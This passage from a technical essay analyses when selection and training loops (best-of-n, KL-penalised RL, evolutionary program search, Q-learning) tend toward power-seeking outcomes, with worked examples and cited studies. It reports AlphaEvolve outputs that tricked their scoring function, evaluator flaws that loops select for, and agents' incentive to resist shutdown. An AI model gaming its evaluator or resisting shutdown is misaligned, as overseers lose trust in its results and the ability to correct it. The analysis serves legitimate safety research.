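Applying a top-tenth quantilizer to the output of another top-tenth quantilizer gives a top-1-percent quantilizer, at least when no scores tie. Repetition can therefore turn weak selection into strong selection. Biologists describe gradual selection with the replicator equation, which *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) gives in this form:

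new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

Everybody's share is divided by the same average, so the average drops out when we compare two types. If fitness stays constant, a type's share after t rounds is proportional to

initial share × fitnessᵗ

Suppose that in a large population of Pac-Man policies, 98 percent die, 1 percent reach the apple and 1 percent reach the cherry. The apple policies have fitness 1.1 and all the others have fitness 1. The policies that reach a fruit outnumber those that die once .01 × 1.1ᵗ + .01 exceeds .98, or 1.1ᵗ exceeds 97, which takes 48 rounds. A procedure that kept only the top tenth each round and copied it to refill the population would be much faster. It would raise the share of apple policies from 1 percent to 10 percent after one round and to 100 percent after two.

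Reward training of language models leads to a very similar formula. Developers often start from a pretrained model and train it to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from where it started. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible result gives each output x a probability proportional to

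P₀(x) × exp(u(x)/β)

where P₀ is the starting model and u is the reward. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, however improbable that output was at first.

If one fruit scores U and the other two outcomes score 0, B wins when exp(U/β) exceeds 97, which means U/β must exceed ln 97, or about 4.57. The orbit has three arrangements, one for each outcome that could score U. Two of them favour B above the threshold, and none do below it.

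The two formulas are the same if fitness is exp(u), because t rounds of selection then multiply each initial share by exp(tu), with t in place of 1/β. Both also have the form of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) treats fitness as new evidence, and Korbak and colleagues treat reward the same way, with the starting model as the prior belief. This is useful for thinking about biased generators. In the fruit example, the evaluator has to provide enough evidence to overcome prior odds of 98 to 1 against each fruit.

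A Boltzmann chooser would produce P₀(x) × exp(u(x)/β) if we added β × ln P₀(x) to the utility of each outcome x. Death therefore starts with a bonus of β × ln 98, or about 4.58β points of utility, relative to either fruit. As with the 3-point bonus for death discussed earlier, the orbit-level tendency fails over the set of all utility functions, but it returns if we keep only those whose two highest values are more than 4.58β apart.

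Best-of-k sampling depends only on how the scores rank the candidates, so it returns the same result if the designer multiplies all the scores by ten. In reward training, that change has the same effect as cutting β to a tenth, and it could switch the result from A to B.

Best-of-k and reward training are otherwise similar. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the distribution of best-of-k outputs approaches the optimum of reward training as outputs get longer, provided that k grows exponentially with their length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) describes a case in which the two coincide. Suppose there is a continuous range of candidates and y is the fraction of proposals that a given candidate beats. Best-of-k multiplies that candidate's probability by k × yᵏ⁻¹, and reward training does the same if the reward is a suitable multiple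 of log y. With finitely many candidates, the match is approximate and improves as their number grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution almost exactly reproduces the reward-training optimum.

The factor k × yᵏ⁻¹ is never larger than k, so drawing a thousand samples can make a candidate at most a thousand times more probable. The factor exp(u/β), by contrast, has no upper limit.

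### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas describe idealised processes. Reward training aims at its optimal distribution, but an actual run may stop far short of it, for instance because the policy never explores the rewarded behaviour. The replicator equation has three complications.

Populations are finite, but the deterministic replicator equation is exact only for infinitely many individuals and interactions. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) derives it as the limit of a random process. If the initial population contains only 20 policies, the chance that any of them reaches the apple is about 18 percent. Even if one does, it may die out by chance. In a large population where the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, a single policy with fitness 1.1 among policies with fitness 1 has its line die out more than 80 percent of the time. The 48 rounds calculated above apply to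 a population so large that chance effects cancel out. The formula also requires constant fitness, but in nature fitness often depends on what the rest of the population is doing.

If a generator proposes a candidate with probability q, the chance of never seeing it in k independent draws is (1 − q)ᵏ. A candidate with probability one in a million therefore has a 99.9 percent chance of being absent from a thousand draws. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) starts its analysis of best-of-k sampling from this formula. It observes that standard ways of sampling from language models often waste draws by repeating the same likely continuation, and it proposes a sampler that spreads the draws more widely. In the Pac-Man example, this would move probability from death to the fruits and lower the k at which the evaluator starts to determine the outcome.

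*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) notes that the simplest form of the replicator equation has no mutation, so a type that is missing at the start never appears.

Mutation introduces new types, but it reaches some more easily than others. For example, a loop might start with a single policy that leads to death and repeatedly make small changes, keeping each one only if it raises the score. Small changes can turn the death policy into one that gets the apple, and the apple policy into one that gets the cherry, but no small change leads straight from death to the cherry. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. The loop stays at death in the two arrangements where death is worth 10. It also stays there if death is worth 5, the apple 0 and the cherry 10, because it would have to accept the lower-scoring apple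 policy before it could reach the cherry. In the other three arrangements, it ends with a fruit.

So the split is three to three instead of four to two, and extra rounds won't change it. Even if B had a thousand further outcomes beyond the apple, the loop would leave death only if the apple scored higher than death, which happens in exactly half the arrangements. With m outcomes one small change away from death, the loop would get stuck at death in one of every m + 1 arrangements. The strength of the tendency in such a loop therefore depends on how many options lie next to A, not on the total size of B.

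This is a more serious obstacle than a biased generator, which enough samples can always overcome. A loop can escape the trap if it occasionally accepts a worse policy or makes a large change, and designers of evolutionary search systems put a lot of work into making such escapes possible.

### Best-of-n sampling from language models

Best-of-k sampling is usually called best-of-n when the generator is a language model. The evaluator may be a reward model (a network that predicts how good an answer is), a set of tests, or another language model acting as a judge.

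A sample of n candidates can't cover everything a language model might write, so the evaluator never fully determines the output. But we can apply the theorem to the smaller set of candidates that are very likely to be sampled. With n = 1,000, for example, any candidate with a probability of at least 1 in 200 appears in more than 99 percent of samples. Best-of-n behaves almost like a maximiser among such candidates. If the part of B in this set contains several copies of the part of A in it, we can expect roughly the usual tendency, as long as rarer candidates aren't selected too often.

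The range of candidates an evaluator can choose from depends on the task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) splits the chance of success into the probability that a correct candidate exists and the probability that the verifier then selects it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96 percent of the time. Under the measured solve rates, the figure is only 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. On those 44, an evaluator that rewards correct answers will rarely have one to choose. Adding a second model may not help much, since the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another model, Gemma-7B, have a correlation of 0.80 across problems.

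With enough samples, the model produces at least one correct answer for 98 percent of the MATH problems, but majority voting, which returns the most common answer, stays near 43 percent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that a vote can succeed only where the model's most common answer is correct. Majority voting is an interesting case for the theorem because it has no separate evaluator that a designer could permute. If we applied it to the biased Pac-Man generator, it would choose death more reliably as k grew. Drawing more samples strengthens selection only if an independent score decides among them.

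Random errors in the score also reduce selection strength. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model produced 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions, and a grader picked one answer per question. A single answer was correct 20.9 percent of the time. A perfect grader raised this to 77.2 percent, the maximum possible with these samples. When the experimenters flipped 10 percent of the grader's verdicts at random, accuracy fell to 53.1 percent. It fell to 28.7 percent with 30 percent flipped, and to 21.1 percent with half flipped, about the same as taking the first answer. A loop with a large n and a noisy evaluator may therefore behave as if n were close to 1.

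Systematic errors, unlike noise, make the loop select for something other than correctness. When the same experiment used a grader that checked only the format of the answer, accuracy fell to 21.3 percent. In the theorem, an evaluator with a systematic flaw is a different parameter, and the loop responds to it just as reliably. Adding judges doesn't necessarily remove such flaws. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a smaller set from the same benchmark, are marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

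It is also possible for the result to change direction as n grows, with the same generator and evaluator throughout. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, and that correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers vary more. For small n the averages decide, so accuracy rises. For large n the extremes decide, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. The two best scores draw level at approximately

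n* = exp(d² / 2s²)

where d is the difference between the averages and s is the difference between the standard deviations. With d = 1 and s = 0.5, this is about 7 samples. With s = 0.25 it is about 3,000.

Yano and colleagues study correct and incorrect answers, but their mathematics also applies to A and B. If an evaluator gives harmless plans higher scores on average, a designer who tests it with ten samples would see harmless plans selected. But if the scores of power-seeking plans vary more, those plans could be selected when there are a thousand samples. Tests at low selection strength are therefore weak evidence of what a loop does at high strength.

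Strong selection takes many samples when outputs are long. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) considers rewards that add up over the parts of an output. In long outputs, the average reward per part tends to be close to the model's usual level, because good and bad parts cancel out. To raise that average by a given amount, best-of-n needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with length. A plan with thousands of steps is a long output, so choosing among complete plans will usually leave the generator's tendencies largely intact. Choosing repeatedly and building on earlier successes takes fewer samples to move far from those tendencies.

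### Evolutionary program search

Evolutionary program search does this with computer programs. A language model modifies existing programs, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the model then modifies the best of them. The best-known examples are FunSearch, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2024, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025. OpenEvolve is a similar open-source system. Later systems include ShinkaEvolve, from September 2025, and CodeEvolve and KernelFoundry, which *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites in versions from March 2026.

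*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A programmer provides instructions, an initial program and an evaluator. The system samples programs from its database and prompts language models to modify them. It then compiles and scores the results, adding only top-ranked, correct programs to the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as deterministic code that runs a program and gives it a numerical score.

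*AgenticEvolve* (2026) compares several of these systems and adds one of its own. Their main differences lie in the generator and the selection rule.

| System | Generator | Evaluator | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Language model that answers one prompt n times | Reward model, tests or judge | Return the highest scorer |
| FunSearch | Language model with high-scoring programs in its prompt | Automatic scoring of each program | Sample high scorers from separate "islands" |
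| AlphaEvolve | Language models that edit programs from the database | Code written by the user | Add top-ranked correct programs; islands or MAP-Elites |
| OpenEvolve | Language model that sees parent and "inspiration" programs | Code written by the user | MAP-Elites archive; islands with occasional migration |
| ShinkaEvolve | Several language models, with adaptive choice among them | Automatic scoring of each program | Parent sampling; rejection of candidates that are not novel |
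| AgenticEvolve | Agent that runs experiments before submitting a program | Formal evaluation of each submission | Population with archives and islands |

Islands are groups of programs that evolve separately, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole population. MAP-Elites is an archive that sorts programs by their behaviour and keeps good ones of each kind, even if another kind scores higher. *RadonBench* (2026), a comparison of search methods in geometry, says that OpenEvolve's archive keeps programs for their behavioural features as well as their fitness. Islands and archives both help with the trap described above, in which every small change to the current policy makes it worse. An archive can keep the equivalent of the apple policy even when death scores higher, so that the cherry stays within reach. ShinkaEvolve's rejection of near-duplicates saves evaluations, but it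 doesn't by itself make an unusual program more likely on the next request.

In *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), changing the evaluator redirected such a loop. The system searches for programs that compute a quantity in particle physics, using a coding agent as generator and an evaluator that the agent can't modify. Different objectives selected different representations of the same physical quantity. This is retargeting in practice, but only across a few sensible objectives, not all the permutations in an orbit. An evolutionary search works by improving on programs that are already fairly good, which helps only if similar programs tend to get similar scores. Scrambling the scores of thousands of programs would therefore probably leave it without useful guidance.

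The loop keeps the candidates that the evaluator scores highest, even when they aren't what the user wanted. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, reports that the system sometimes found programs that raised the score by returning an unexpected type of data, which tricked the scoring function. Users spent many months adjusting their specifications to get valid solutions. This suggests that the selection is strong enough to find outputs nobody asked for, but it doesn't involve power, which depends on what the programs can affect once they run.

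Limits on the generator can rule out some outcomes however candidates are scored. In the *RadonBench* experiments, OpenEvolve could change only four functions in each program. The surrounding code, the resource limits and the external evaluator stayed fixed. If no combination of those four functions can produce an outcome in B, no permutation of the evaluator will make the loop select one.

The candidates these loops produce can themselves be search procedures. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* mainly uses AlphaEvolve in what it calls "search mode", where the evolving programs search for a mathematical object instead of constructing it directly. One compute-intensive call to a language model then produces a program that can make many attempts, each using little compute. This greatly expands the range of objects the loop can reach, so it may evaluate some that the language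 model would almost never write down itself.

AlphaEvolve's generator also receives information about the goal from outside the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the user's specification includes text that goes into the prompt and helps the model understand the user's goal. If we permute the evaluator's scores but leave this text unchanged, the language model keeps proposing programs suited to the old goal. The text is therefore another source of bias in the generator, which strong selection may or may not overcome. We could avoid this by treating the text and the evaluator as a single parameter and changing both together.

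The bias from the text is likely to be larger in *AgenticEvolve*. The earlier systems, in their default settings, produce each candidate with a single request to a model that can't run code, whereas the generator in *AgenticEvolve* is an agent that develops programs through experiments before submitting them. A good deal of selection therefore happens before the official evaluator scores anything, and a designer who replaced only the evaluator would leave those experiments aimed at the old goal.

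## Loops that train a policy by reward

We can calculate what best-of-k sampling returns because its generator stays fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the generator after every round, and nobody can write down a formula for the policy that a large neural network ends up with after thousands of small adjustments. In 2021, Turner proposed a criterion that doesn't require such a formula. It depends only on how the probabilities of the training process's possible results change with the reward function, so we can treat the process itself as a black box.

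### The training criterion

Let f(X | u) be the probability that training with the reward function u produces a policy that brings about an outcome in the set X. Training involves chance, for instance in the network's initial weights, and f averages over it. Suppose that B contains n copies of A, made by the permutations φ₁, …, φₙ. Turner's criterion is that

f(A | u) ≤ f(φᵢ·A | φᵢ·u)

for each of these permutations and for every reward function u in a set that is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains every permuted version of each of its members. In words, if we move A's rewards to one of its copies, training must be at least as likely to produce that copy as it was to produce A. For example, suppose a simulated robot learns to run east when its reward is the distance it covers eastwards. If we change the reward to the distance northwards, it must learn to run north at least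 as reliably.

Turner concludes from this that training has an orbit-level tendency towards B with factor n. Each φᵢ turns a reward function that favours A into one that favours B, by the same argument as in the proof of Theorem A.13 but with the criterion replacing invariance under joint permutation. That is enough for a factor of 1, but for larger n we also have to rule out duplicates among the resulting reward functions. This is easy if every policy ends in either A or B. Training on a reward function that favours A then gives A more than half the probability, so a duplicate would have to give more than half to each of two separate copies of A, which is impossible.

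If some policies end in neither set, the criterion as Turner stated it guarantees only a factor of 1. For example, suppose Pac-Man has four possible outcomes, which are death, the apple, the cherry and running out of time. We can split the arrangements of four different rewards into two halves so that swapping any two rewards always moves an arrangement into the other half. Suppose that in the first half, training leads to death with probability .5 and to each fruit with probability .2, while in the second it never leads to death and leads to each fruit with probability .5. The inequality holds for every arrangement, but only half of them favour B, and a factor of 2 would require two-thirds. The later definition of n-retargetability closes this gap because it allows no duplicates.

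One advantage of the criterion is that we can test it. We can't train on every reward function, but we can try a variety of them in a simulated environment and see whether training follows the reward.

### Three actions and a trillion actions

Turner works through two small cases with tabular Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated reward for each action. In the first case, the agent can go up, right or down, and each action leads to a different final state. One state gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. On each of 100 attempts, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it tries one of the others at random. It then replaces its estimate for that action with the reward it received. All the estimates start at −100, so the agent sticks with the first action it tried and learns about the others only through random tries.

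It misses the reward only if it never tries the rewarded action. The first attempt misses with probability 2/3, and each of the other 99 misses with probability 1 − ε/2, so the chance of missing every time is

(2/3) × (1 − ε/2)⁹⁹

For ε = 0.1 this is about 0.4 percent. Let A contain the state below, and B the states above and to the right. The three actions are equally easy to find, so moving the reward changes the learned policy to match, and the criterion holds. Two of the three reward functions favour B.

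In the second case there are a trillion actions. Two lead to the state on the right, and the rest are divided equally between up and down. With ε = .1, the agent tries about 11 different actions in 100 attempts, so it has about a 1 in 46 billion chance of finding a reward on the right. It finds a reward below more than 99 percent of the time. The criterion isn't met, because it requires the chance of finding a reward on the right to be at least as large as the chance of finding one below.

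The table gives the probability that the learned policy leads down.

| Position of the reward | Three actions | A trillion actions |
|---|---|---|
| Down | .996 | .997 |
| Up | .002 | .003 |
| Right | .002 | just under .5 |

When the reward is on the right, the trillion-action agent receives only zeros and ends up wherever its first few attempts happened to take it. Two of the three reward functions still favour B, but only slightly, because up and right together have two more actions than down. If a thousand more actions led down than up, two of the three would favour A. With enough attempts, the agent would find the reward wherever it was and the usual tendency would return, but finding one of the two actions that lead right would take about five trillion attempts on average.

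### A bandit with five arms

Turner and Tadepalli apply the same reasoning to the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game. The player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If each first move has a fixed reward of its own, the problem is what statisticians call a bandit, after the slot machine, with five arms. A contains only "down" and B contains the other four moves. The learner again tries random alternatives with probability ε, and makes T attempts. If one move is strictly the best, the probability that training finds it is at least

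1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ

because even when the best move doesn't look best yet, each attempt has an ε/4 chance of trying it. For ε = .1 and T = 100, the bound is 1 − .975¹⁰⁰, or about 92 percent. The learner therefore behaves almost like a maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli show that it is 4-retargetable, by swapping the reward for "down" with each of the other four. Five different rewards have 120 arrangements, of which 24 make "down" the best move and 96 make another move the best, so the tendency is four to one.

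This result does not require good exploration. With ε = .01 the bound is only 22 percent, but the tendency remains, because a learner that starts with the same estimate for all five moves treats them alike. If it learns to go down with some probability, it learns to jump with the same probability when we exchange the two rewards. (Turner and Tadepalli allow any starting estimates, but the symmetry argument in their proof works only if the estimates are equal.) Poor exploration weakens the reward's influence on all five moves equally, and if it is poor enough, no reward function favours A at all. Exploration limits retargeting when some outcomes are much harder to find than others, as they certainly are in the rest of Montezuma's Revenge.

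### Leaving the first room

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player avoids traps and collects treasure. The game is notoriously hard for learning algorithms because points are so rare. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether training tends to produce agents that leave the first room. They trained no agents themselves, and argue from a map of the level and other researchers' results.

They first distinguish retargeting over actions from retargeting over outcomes. Suppose the agent will die unless its first move is down. A learner that responds only to the reward for the first move will usually choose one of the other four moves and die. But for most reward functions over later outcomes, going down is best, since the agent has to survive to reach most of those outcomes.

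Suppose an agent is rewarded for whatever is on the screen at step 1,000, and can find and reach the best screen without error. It can reach far more screens, with different scenery, points and inventories, if it leaves the first room. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the agent tends to leave, by a factor equal to the number of final screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down.

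A reward function that gives every screen its own number would look like random noise to a human, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider a more compact kind, with one weight for each of four items: keys, swords, torches and amulets. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or nothing. One that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three gives a three-to-one tendency to leave.

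They state this result for all possible weights, but their proof covers only positive ones. For positive weights the true advantage is larger, because their list of what the agent can collect shows that it can finish with both a sword and a key, which is worth more than a key alone. An exact maximiser would therefore leave the room under every set of positive weights.

In actual training, however, DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table, scored zero in this game in experiments published in 2015. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up even the first key, which the agent needs to leave the room. All the other items are in other rooms, so every reward DQN received was zero and would have been zero under any item weights. Changing the weights would therefore not have changed what it learned. Like the Pac-Man that always runs into the ghost, DQN cannot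 be retargetable out of the first room.

Another algorithm might also be able to explore the three rooms to the right, one of which contains a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if it stays for the key, the key must have the higher weight, so swapping the two weights will make it go for the sword. This reasoning suits an agent that pursues one item at a time, since an agent that could reliably collect both would leave the room whichever item had the higher weight. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which solved the game in work published in 2021, to be even easier to retarget, because it can discover many outcomes and record how to return to them.

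From such cases, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are often impressive because we can retarget them. Suppose an agent in a game gets a reward of 1 for its starting position and 0 everywhere else. Any reasonable algorithm will teach it to stay put. If we swap that reward with the reward for finishing the game, only a very good explorer will learn to finish. Most algorithms in 2022 could not. Turner and Tadepalli thought the same limitation kept the agents of the time safe, because the agents had an incentive to resist being switched off but could not learn the long sequences of actions this would take.

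### Rewards that carry no information

Turner and Tadepalli exclude the item-based reward function whose weights are all zero. Permuting its four zeros changes nothing, so its orbit has a single member. If a network stays in the first room when it gets no reward, no permutation can redirect it, and this one orbit is enough to break the tendency. The same applies to any reward function that gives every outcome the same value, and the learner's bias then determines what the policy does.

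GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, has the model write a group of answers to one question, then makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. If every answer scores zero, none is above or below the average, so the model stays as it was, like DQN in the first room, as *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains.

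Random rewards also contain no information about the answers, but they still change the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

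The review lists three competing explanations and considers the question open. The first is that clipping, a limit on the size of each update, amplifies Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. The second is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that the training activates stored answers. The third is the model's general strength, since similar gains sometimes appear outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likens clipped training on random rewards to methods that simply make a model more confident, and holds that the reward itself contributes little.

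*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the learner's contribution by training two checkpoints of the OLMo-2 model on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. Any accidental pattern in the rewards was the same for both, but the results still differed, so the cause must lie in the checkpoints themselves. We would expect this if the learner's bias determines the result when the reward gives no useful information.

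### The case that training only reweights

Language models offer a partial test of whether better algorithms are easier to retarget. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning gives these models new abilities or only makes their existing ones more reliable. If it can only reweight what the starting model already does, as in the formula that multiplies the model's original probabilities by a factor for reward, then changing the reward will have little effect on outcomes that the starting model almost never reaches.

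The main evidence for reweighting comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after training with automatically checkable rewards. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, and at large k it shows how many problems a model can solve within a realistic number of attempts.

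Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model on several mathematics benchmarks, with further tests on programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small. When k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems at k = 128. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. So if a developer later changed the reward and continued from the trained model, some solutions would be harder to find than from the base model.

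The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms by measuring how far the trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. On problems similar to the training set, the gap ranged from 42.6 to 43.9 points. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's worked answers, did increase the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts.

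*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover in a much smaller experiment with Qwen3-14B. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and pass@4 through pass@16 by about 4.8, but the base model was ahead at pass@64. The test had only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.8 points amounts to between one and two problems.

A common objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives credit only when both the reasoning and the final answer are correct, and by that measure the trained models stay ahead at every k. But luck can't easily explain all of Yue and colleagues' findings. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 very hard questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one sound base-model solution for 24 of them. They also found the crossover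 in programming, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible. The programming result is the stronger reply, because the hand-checked sample is small.

### The case for new abilities

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on a made-up grammar of symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what it had seen before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a string to a single symbol, and got a reward only for a well-formed answer that ended in the right symbol. Harder problems needed more elementary steps than an answer had room for, so the model could solve them only by finding shortcuts.

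The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, though it had not trained on either group. The researchers checked every step against the grammar and found that the model had learned to merge steps. If "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", it could go straight from "bae" to "a". Merged steps became more common than elementary ones after about 12,500 rounds of training.

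Imitating the model's own successful answers worked well at first and then levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that imitation also copies any invalid steps in a successful answer. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are common in the failures. The researchers obtained a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying Boolean circuits. But whether the shortcuts emerged depended on what the model had practised in pretraining.

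The mix of problems also helped, because it gave the base model some successes to learn from. The easiest group supplied 60 percent of the training problems, and the base model could already solve half of the held-out problems at that level within 64 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that in standard training, the problems that most require new reasoning give no reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* reports that adding easier problems gets training started without any change to the algorithm.

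Partial credit can have the same effect. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks that the starting model did not solve in any of its attempts. Training failed when the reward required a program to pass every test. The experimenters then gave credit for each test passed, which produced some learning even though fewer than 1 percent of programs passed them all. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the model made little progress for about another 450 steps. It then began to succeed, and pass@k eventually rose by nearly 100 points.

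The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on earlier stages of training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it mostly sharpened models that had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions. When it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) draws a general distinction that fits these results. Training under a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model reweights behaviour that was already within reach, while creating a new capability requires exploring behaviour to which the starting model gives little probability.

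### Tasks with many steps

The studies that found only reweighting mostly gave the model one chance to write a complete answer. Yue and colleagues suggested that their results might be due to the model not interacting with an environment. Agents that search, run code or play games, by contrast, see the result of each action before choosing the next.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches the agent could make in each. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning and another by imitation of expert examples, using 200 questions. They tested each version on three sets of 100 problems, with 64 attempts at each problem and up to five searches per attempt. The table shows how many problems each version solved at least once.

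| Type of problem | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without searches | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The third row contains questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent must identify the director before it can search for the nationality. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on such tasks. However, the trained agent and the base model differed on only six problems, of which the trained agent solved five and the base model solved one. If each difference were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, since reinforcement learning solved nine problems that imitation missed and missed only one that imitation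 solved.

*KARL* (2026) also found that training a search agent raised its best score for any given number of attempts, and that the agent solved some prompts it had never solved before training.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain well how reweighting can produce something new. On four interactive benchmarks, the trained model solved more problems than the base model as the number of attempts grew. Yet when both models started from the same position, the trained model's next action was better in only 46.8 percent of positions in a programming task and 42.8 percent in FrozenLake, a grid-crossing game. It was better at recovering from mistakes. Right after a deliberate error, it chose the better action in 67.3 percent of positions in the programming task and 65.7 percent in FrozenLake.

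Most of the trained model's individual actions were also fairly plausible for the base model, but whole successful runs were not. On a set of tasks in a computer terminal, the trained model's successful runs were typically about e²²⁸ times as probable under the trained model as under the base model. This ratio exaggerates the difference in behaviour, because it compares the exact wording of each run and the same plan can be worded in many ways. Still, training can make success far more likely without teaching the model any new steps. If a task takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right with probability .1, it will complete the task about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each probability to .9, the model will complete it about 35 percent of the time.

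So both sides of the dispute can be right, and whether we call the result a new ability hardly matters for the theorem, which compares the probabilities of outcomes. Training can raise an outcome's probability from practically zero to a substantial level by reweighting many small steps, which is especially relevant to power-seeking because it usually takes many steps. The advantage depends on having enough steps. Zhu and colleagues found that it shrank when they limited the number of turns, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

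These experiments give Turner and Tadepalli's speculation some support, because they show that training can reach outcomes that the starting model almost never reached. But they cover only half of what retargetability requires. They reward correct answers or completed tasks, and do not permute the rewards and train again. A permutation could easily assign the highest reward to an outcome that is much harder to learn.

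How easily an algorithm can be retargeted also depends on why it succeeds. Much of the progress beyond the base model came from easier problems or partial credit, which designers chose with a particular goal in mind. For example, credit for each passed test guides the policy towards a program that passes them all. If we rewarded a different final outcome but kept the same partial credit, that credit would guide the policy the wrong way. In 2021, Turner raised this issue with the criterion, asking whether the extra guidance helps at least as much for the permuted reward functions as for the original. An algorithm that needs less of this guidance should meet the criterion for a wider range of reward functions. One that does better only because its designers improved the guidance towards their chosen goal may be no easier to retarget than before.

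## Which evaluators the count includes

The retargetability theorem gives every member of an orbit equal weight, including evaluators that nobody would write. To conclude that a selection loop will probably favour B, we also need to know how likely people are to choose each evaluator.

### From a count to a probability

Suppose Pac-Man always picks the outcome with the highest utility, and a designer gives him one of the six arrangements of the utilities 10, 5 and 0. The theorem counts four arrangements that favour survival and two that favour death, however the designer chooses among them. If she rolls a die, the arrangement she gives him favours survival two times in three. If she wants Pac-Man to live, she never gives death the 10, and the arrangement always favours survival. If she wants to test the death animation and gives death the 10 nine times in ten, the arrangement favours survival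 one time in ten.

The count becomes a probability if all evaluators in the same orbit are equally likely, though a weaker condition is enough. The proof pairs each evaluator that favours A with n matches that favour B, and never uses the same match twice. If each match is at least as likely as the evaluator it is paired with, the evaluators that favour B are together at least n times as likely as those that favour A.

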